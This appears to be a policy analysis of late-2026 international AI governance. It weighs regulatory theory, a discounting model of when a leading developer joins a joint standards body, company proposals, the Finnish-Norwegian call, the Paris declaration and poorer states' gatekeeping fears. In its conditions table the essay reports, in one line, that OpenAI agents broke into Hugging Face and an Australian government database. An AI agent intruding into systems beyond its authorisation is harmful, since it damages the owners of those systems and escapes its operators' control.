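In *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods suspect that international rules often serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. They argue that changing the rules to serve the public interest requires broad demand and an open forum. For demand to form, people must learn how the present rules harm them, often through a scandal or disaster, and find allies with money or public office and a workable alternative. The forum needs fair and transparent procedures so that newcomers are heard. If there is demand but the forum is closed, insiders write the new rules and make a few concessions. An open forum draws only the industry's representatives if few people outside the industry care.

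*The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) finds that participants in the private bodies that write accounting and product standards win by learning the agenda early and speaking with one voice. Their ability to do this depends on how well their national system fits the international one. In ISO and the IEC, Europeans had an advantage because their countries had well-organised national standards bodies, while hundreds of American organisations competed with each other. In accounting, Americans had the advantage because they had one strong standard-setter and Europe had many.

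A leading AI developer could conclude from this that it can accept an international standard fairly safely, provided that specialists write the standard in a private forum. The developer knows what next year's models can do before any regulator does, and it has only a few peers to agree a position with.

### When would a leader join?

Ikenberry's argument depends on how soon the leader expects to lose its lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader gets 10 units of value a year by setting the rules alone, counting profit, security, influence and everything else it values. Once rivals catch up, it gets 6 a year. If it joins a joint body now, it gets 8 every year. The offer of 8 is open only while the leader is ahead, because rivals that have caught up have no reason to offer such good terms.

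The leader's patience is its discount factor, *δ*, the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. With *δ* = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. If the lead lasts *T* years, going alone is worth (10 − 4*δ*ᵀ)/(1 − *δ*) in total, and joining is worth 8/(1 − *δ*). Joining is better if *δ*ᵀ is more than ½, which means the leader must give the first year after its lead ends more than half the weight it gives this year.

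| Weight on next year (*δ*) | Longest lead, in whole years, at which the leader joins | Value of going alone with a three-year lead | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 131.4 | 160.0 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 39.8 | 40.0 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 28.8 | 26.7 |

With the same three-year lead, a patient leader joins and an impatient one stays out. A leader that knew exactly when rivals would catch up should collect 10 until the last moment and then join. A leader that doesn't know the date can't plan this way. Suppose that each year there is a chance *q* that rivals catch up and the offer disappears. Waiting one more year gains 2 now but risks losing 2 in every later year, so the leader should join at once if *q* is more than (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. This threshold is about 11% for a leader with *δ* = 0.9 and 43% for one with *δ* = 0.7.

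If the leader suspects that other members will cheat, it may value the joint body at 7 instead of 8. The patient leader with *δ* = 0.9 then joins only if its lead will last two years or less, compared with six before. Verification therefore makes leaders, as well as followers, more willing to join. In Gruber's case, other countries adopt the leader's standard anyway, so the leader might still get 8 after rivals catch up. It then has no reason to join, however soon they catch up.

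The evidence on when the lead will end is mixed. After the June shutdown, Anthropic found that a Chinese model could do the exploit task that had worried officials in Washington, which suggests the lead is short in at least some abilities. But AI now speeds up AI research, so a developer that is slightly ahead could extend its lead and might never lose it. Officials who expect that will refuse even a generous offer.

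Companies and governments also differ in how far ahead they look. A president who considered only the two years left in his term, and gave them equal weight, would join only if the lead would last less than another year. A company's founders may look further ahead, though shareholders may not let them. A company also benefits less from American control than the US government does, because the government can shut down its models without warning.

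### What the companies offered

At the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings considers the proposal self-serving, because differing national rules would break up the companies' market. It still thinks the G7 should accept it, provided governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

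The three chief executives then published more detailed plans, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares. Amodei wanted an American agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from the start. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, which would be voluntary at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI came closest to proposing an international institution. His forum would certify countries as well as companies and reward compliance with access to frontier models and markets. All three wanted the United States to set the terms.

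In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement with a slightly different request. It asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports experts' explanation that no laboratory wants to slow down alone, so the laboratories want someone neutral to check that they are all slowing down together. The joint body is worth 7 because of this same problem, since its members may cheat.

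On 9 September, OpenAI called for Congress to pass mandatory safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company would support state laws until then, and would build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". Compatible international standards would follow, including on when development should slow or stop. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, argued that the United States needs credible standards at home before it can lead abroad. That is reasonable as diplomacy, but it also means other countries would join after American companies had written the first draft, a position from which Büthe and Mattli would expect those companies to win.

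Two weeks later, on 23 September, Amodei and Altman spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he also asked for verification and for international reporting of serious incidents. The weapons ban would require little change from Anthropic, because its own policy already aims to prevent such help. Verification would require more, because outsiders would need to see information that the company now redacts.

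Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Such speeches are fair evidence that the companies would accept some outside rules, but weaker evidence that they would hand over control, since nobody in the room had the power to accept such an offer.

### What governments want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States at the same meeting, warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The position is at least a year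 old. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Kratsios saying at an earlier UN meeting that the United States would "totally reject" central control by international bodies.

Kratsios said that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, and that the UN should help them build expertise at home. Few governments could judge a frontier model today, so a world regulator might well depend on developers for its opinions. But states can build expertise more cheaply together than apart, and his argument is not a reason to refuse a joint body once they have that expertise.

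The administration also has its own plan to set standards by spreading American technology, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The administration's Pax Silica initiative, launched in 2025, brings countries together on supply chains for chips, AI and raw materials. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* reports that nearly three dozen countries have signed a declaration on AI regulatory policy under the initiative. Norway joined Pax Silica even though its prime minister helped write the call for an international institution.

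This seems to fit most of Gruber's theory. But in that theory, the states that join a leader's club would have preferred that it had never existed, and nothing shows that this is true of Pax Silica's members. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* presents membership as a gain for the country's economy and security. Norway may want both arrangements.

China speaks much more favourably of the UN than the United States does. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development and security. China also founded the AI organisation in Shanghai. So far its support has required no concessions, because no one has asked Chinese developers to admit foreign testers. American opposition lets China sound cooperative without having to say whether it would agree to such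 testing.

The two governments have nevertheless reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among the results of the UN week. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, and AI was on the agenda. Under Drezner's theory, the agreement would matter more than any number of speeches by smaller states, but it falls far short of a common test for models.

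#### The call of September and the declaration of November

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the full text and names. In November, France brought together companies and a smaller group of governments. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text they signed.

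| | Finnish-Norwegian call, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories in the official text | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | 9 governments and 9 companies |
| New institution | UN members should explore one that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states when models cross capability thresholds | None; signatories will explore whether "a cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help |
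| Who checks developers | Independent evaluators with enough access, and mandatory tests before release | National authorities, with independent evaluators |
| Notable absences | United States, China, Britain, France | United States, China, Google, Meta |

Press counts of the Paris signatories vary because the list was still growing, and official counts vary too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four people from civil society groups. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text leaves it out. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call are on the Dutch list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

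The September call asks for more. Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the call asks UN members only to "explore" such a body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call leaves the thresholds and the testing regime for later negotiation. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws instead, with large fines or prison for executives, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The EU could do its part without American consent.

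The Paris text is not legally binding, but both states and companies signed it, and some of its promises are concrete. Developers promise to be able to shut a model down even during training and internal use, a stage that most rules don't cover. The signatories will publish the harmless parts of their evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a shared repository. Developers also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the main national authority is American, and Congress has not given it binding standards for frontier models, so this promise adds little in the United States until Congress acts.

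In the declaration, developers promised to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that now chooses its own testers can continue to do so. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, had no objection to the content but told Global News that the declaration would not work unless regulators followed it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

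Drezner would call such a text a sham standard. That may be too harsh, because the 2024 Seoul commitments had no penalties either, and some companies still wrote safety frameworks after signing them. It is also mildly encouraging that the US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), although BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* confirms that his government did not sign.

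#### Pacing or gatekeeping?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. Many speakers worried less about losing control of AI models than about being shut out. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his remark and others like it. Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. Nigeria refused to give up its technological future to "paranoia", and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

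These governments disagree about regulation. Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. But most of them would judge a new body by whether it gave them models, computing power and training, and neither the September call nor the Paris text guarantees any of these. The call includes the goal of not widening the gap between countries, and the Paris text supports making evaluation results more accessible across regions. Access to results is useful to a regulator in Nairobi but doesn't help a Kenyan hospital that wants the model.

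Poorer states have some bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals, which the industry needs. Poorer states could also make a safety body look illegitimate by refusing to join it, or join the Shanghai-based one instead.

### Do the leading companies want rules that keep rivals out?

Smaller companies make a similar complaint about the leading developers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, for example, called their planned standards authority a cartel. The economic argument is that testing, security and legal advice cost a large developer little more than a small one, so strict rules can protect the large companies that ask for them from smaller competitors. If compliance costs $25 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million and 0.05% for one that brings in $50 billion. Axios points out that the three leaders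 already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification would require.

OpenAI replies that the rules would not apply to small companies. Lehane wants requirements only for the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. He says these requirements should not restrict open-weight models as such, because most of them compete on cost and control rather than capability. He also says that frontier laboratories now largely write their own rules, so public standards would take power away from them.

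Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June (2026) sets numerical thresholds for the same idea. A developer would be covered only if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these thresholds every year. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its penalties in court. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

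The limits answer the criticism for start-ups, but less well for a mid-sized challenger, which would exceed them just as it began to threaten the leaders. Still, exempting challengers completely would be hard to defend, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it comes from a smaller company.

The more important issue is who sets the threshold and runs the tests. Under Anthropic's framework, a public agency would set the threshold and independent evaluators would run the tests, so a rival could get its model approved by passing the same tests as everyone else. In the planned industry authority, the three founders would strongly influence both. Gomez's charge is therefore much stronger against the authority, which is closer to starting work, than against Anthropic's proposed law.

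Gomez also has his own interests. Cohere would gain from lighter obligations, and the Canadian government announced this autumn that it would invest $1.6 billion in the company. But Cohere signed the Paris declaration, which suggests it objects more to who would be in charge than to having standards.

### The conditions in December 2026

Together, the theories and the example give seven conditions for an agreed transition. A displacement like Marconi's could happen without some of them, but only if the home state took part.

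| Condition | Where it comes from | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand outside the industry | Mattli and Woods | Met | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government database; 22 leaders signed the September call |
| Leading developers expect to do better under common rules than alone | Ikenberry, and the example | Partly met | Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris, Google and Meta did not, and the three chief executives want American leadership |
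| The home state expects the same | Ikenberry and Gruber | Unmet | Washington rejects global governance and is recruiting countries to its own initiative |
| The great powers agree on the core of the rules | Drezner | Partly met | The United States and China have a narrow agreement on incidents but none on testing |
| An open forum has the power to decide | Mattli and Woods | Unmet | The UN's Dialogue is open to all states but cannot adopt rules; the Paris text leaves oversight to national authorities |
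| Each party can check that the others comply | The example | Unmet | Verification is a stated aim, but no international body has the necessary access |
| Small developers and poorer states are not shut out | The exclusion charge and the fear of gatekeeping | Partly met | Anthropic and OpenAI would exempt small developers; nobody has guaranteed poorer states access |

The marks are matters of judgement, and the second condition is the most debatable because a company can praise common rules while expecting its home state to block them. A better test would be whether Anthropic lobbied against the American position or accepted foreign testers before any law required it to.

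American refusal directly hinders two of the other conditions. No forum can decide much about frontier models without the United States, where most of them are made, and no inspector can enter an American laboratory if the US government objects. But a change in the American position alone would not be enough. If the United States offered to join a body that it led, China would probably stay out, and many poorer states would see the body as a gatekeeper.

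Three developments could make the United States more willing to agree to a transition. Chinese models could catch up, which would end the American lead. A serious accident could persuade officials that rivals' carelessness endangers Americans, and that going alone is worth less than they had thought. Or large markets could require the same tests before buying, which would reduce what the United States gains from a standard of its own. The first two are mostly outside anyone's control.

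A narrow agreement needs fewer of these conditions than a full transfer. States could extend the American-Chinese arrangement on incidents to other countries without creating a regulator. The Paris signatories recognised the value of a common way to classify incidents but did not promise to adopt one. Britain wants its 2027 G20 presidency to produce a single set of global principles and standards. Unlike the Paris group, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but Pakistan, Barbados and Nigeria have no seats of their own.
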